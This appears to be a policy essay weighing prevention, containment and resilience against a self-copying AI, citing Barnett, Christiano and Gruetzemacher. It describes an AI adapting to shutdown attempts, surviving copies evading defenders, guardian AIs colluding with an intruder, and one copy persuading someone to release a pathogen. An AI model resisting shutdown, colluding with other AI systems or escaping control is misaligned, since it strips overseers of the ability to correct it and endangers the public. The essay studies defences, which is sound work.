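Barnett argues that governments should stop anyone from training a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to monitor inference, and nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy. If someone released one that could copy itself and adapt to attempts at shutdown, he thinks stopping it could be extraordinarily difficult. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. Even these might fail,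 because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

Prevention has some practical advantages. Training still takes large clusters, and few researchers can advance the frontier. The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite distrusting each other. Ansari discusses proposals that would require cryptographic approval from several parties before a large training run could start, though nobody has built a prototype.

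But governments would have to act before they saw the danger. Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return, and that people may recognise one only after passing it. Prevention also has to become stricter as training gets cheaper, and would eventually have to cover small machines unless it includes limits on research.

Those who hope to contain such an AI can point to Christiano's argument that people with most of the world's resources could copy any strategy used by an unaligned AI with fewer resources. If many aligned systems protected computers and searched for intruders, a few surviving copies of the AI might do no more harm than old computer viruses do now. Defenders would only need to remove copies faster than they multiplied and keep the remaining ones away from anything dangerous.

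Containment needs defenders with stronger AI, well-protected computers and guardians that do not share the intruder's faults. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a reason to doubt that the guardians would be free of those faults, because guardians built from the same model as the intruder might join it. Containment also fails if one surviving copy can do irreversible harm, for example by persuading someone to release a pathogen.

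Gruetzemacher's work on resilience takes a position between the two. He wants engineers to protect critical systems with safeguards that even a very capable AI could not talk or hack its way around, such as physical switches that only people can operate and hardware that requires cryptographic permission. These could make regaining control very costly, rather than impossible, in some cases. Stocks of food and medicine would make officials more willing to order a shutdown. He also thinks an AI might be less likely to attempt a takeover if it were unsure of success. That could work on a system that plans ahead, but not on one that expects to be deleted whatever it does.

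Barnett has the better case on timing, because not training the model is the only measure here that works without finding every copy or winning a contest afterwards. But universal monitoring is a poor fallback if prevention fails, since Barnett himself doubts that it could stop people from running a leaked model. Officials would then need containment even if they had not planned for it.

Supporters of either view have reasons to track new chips and register large clusters now, since prevention requires knowing where training can happen and containment requires knowing which machines to switch off. The two sides disagree about whether companies should keep training more capable models while aligned guardians remain unproven.
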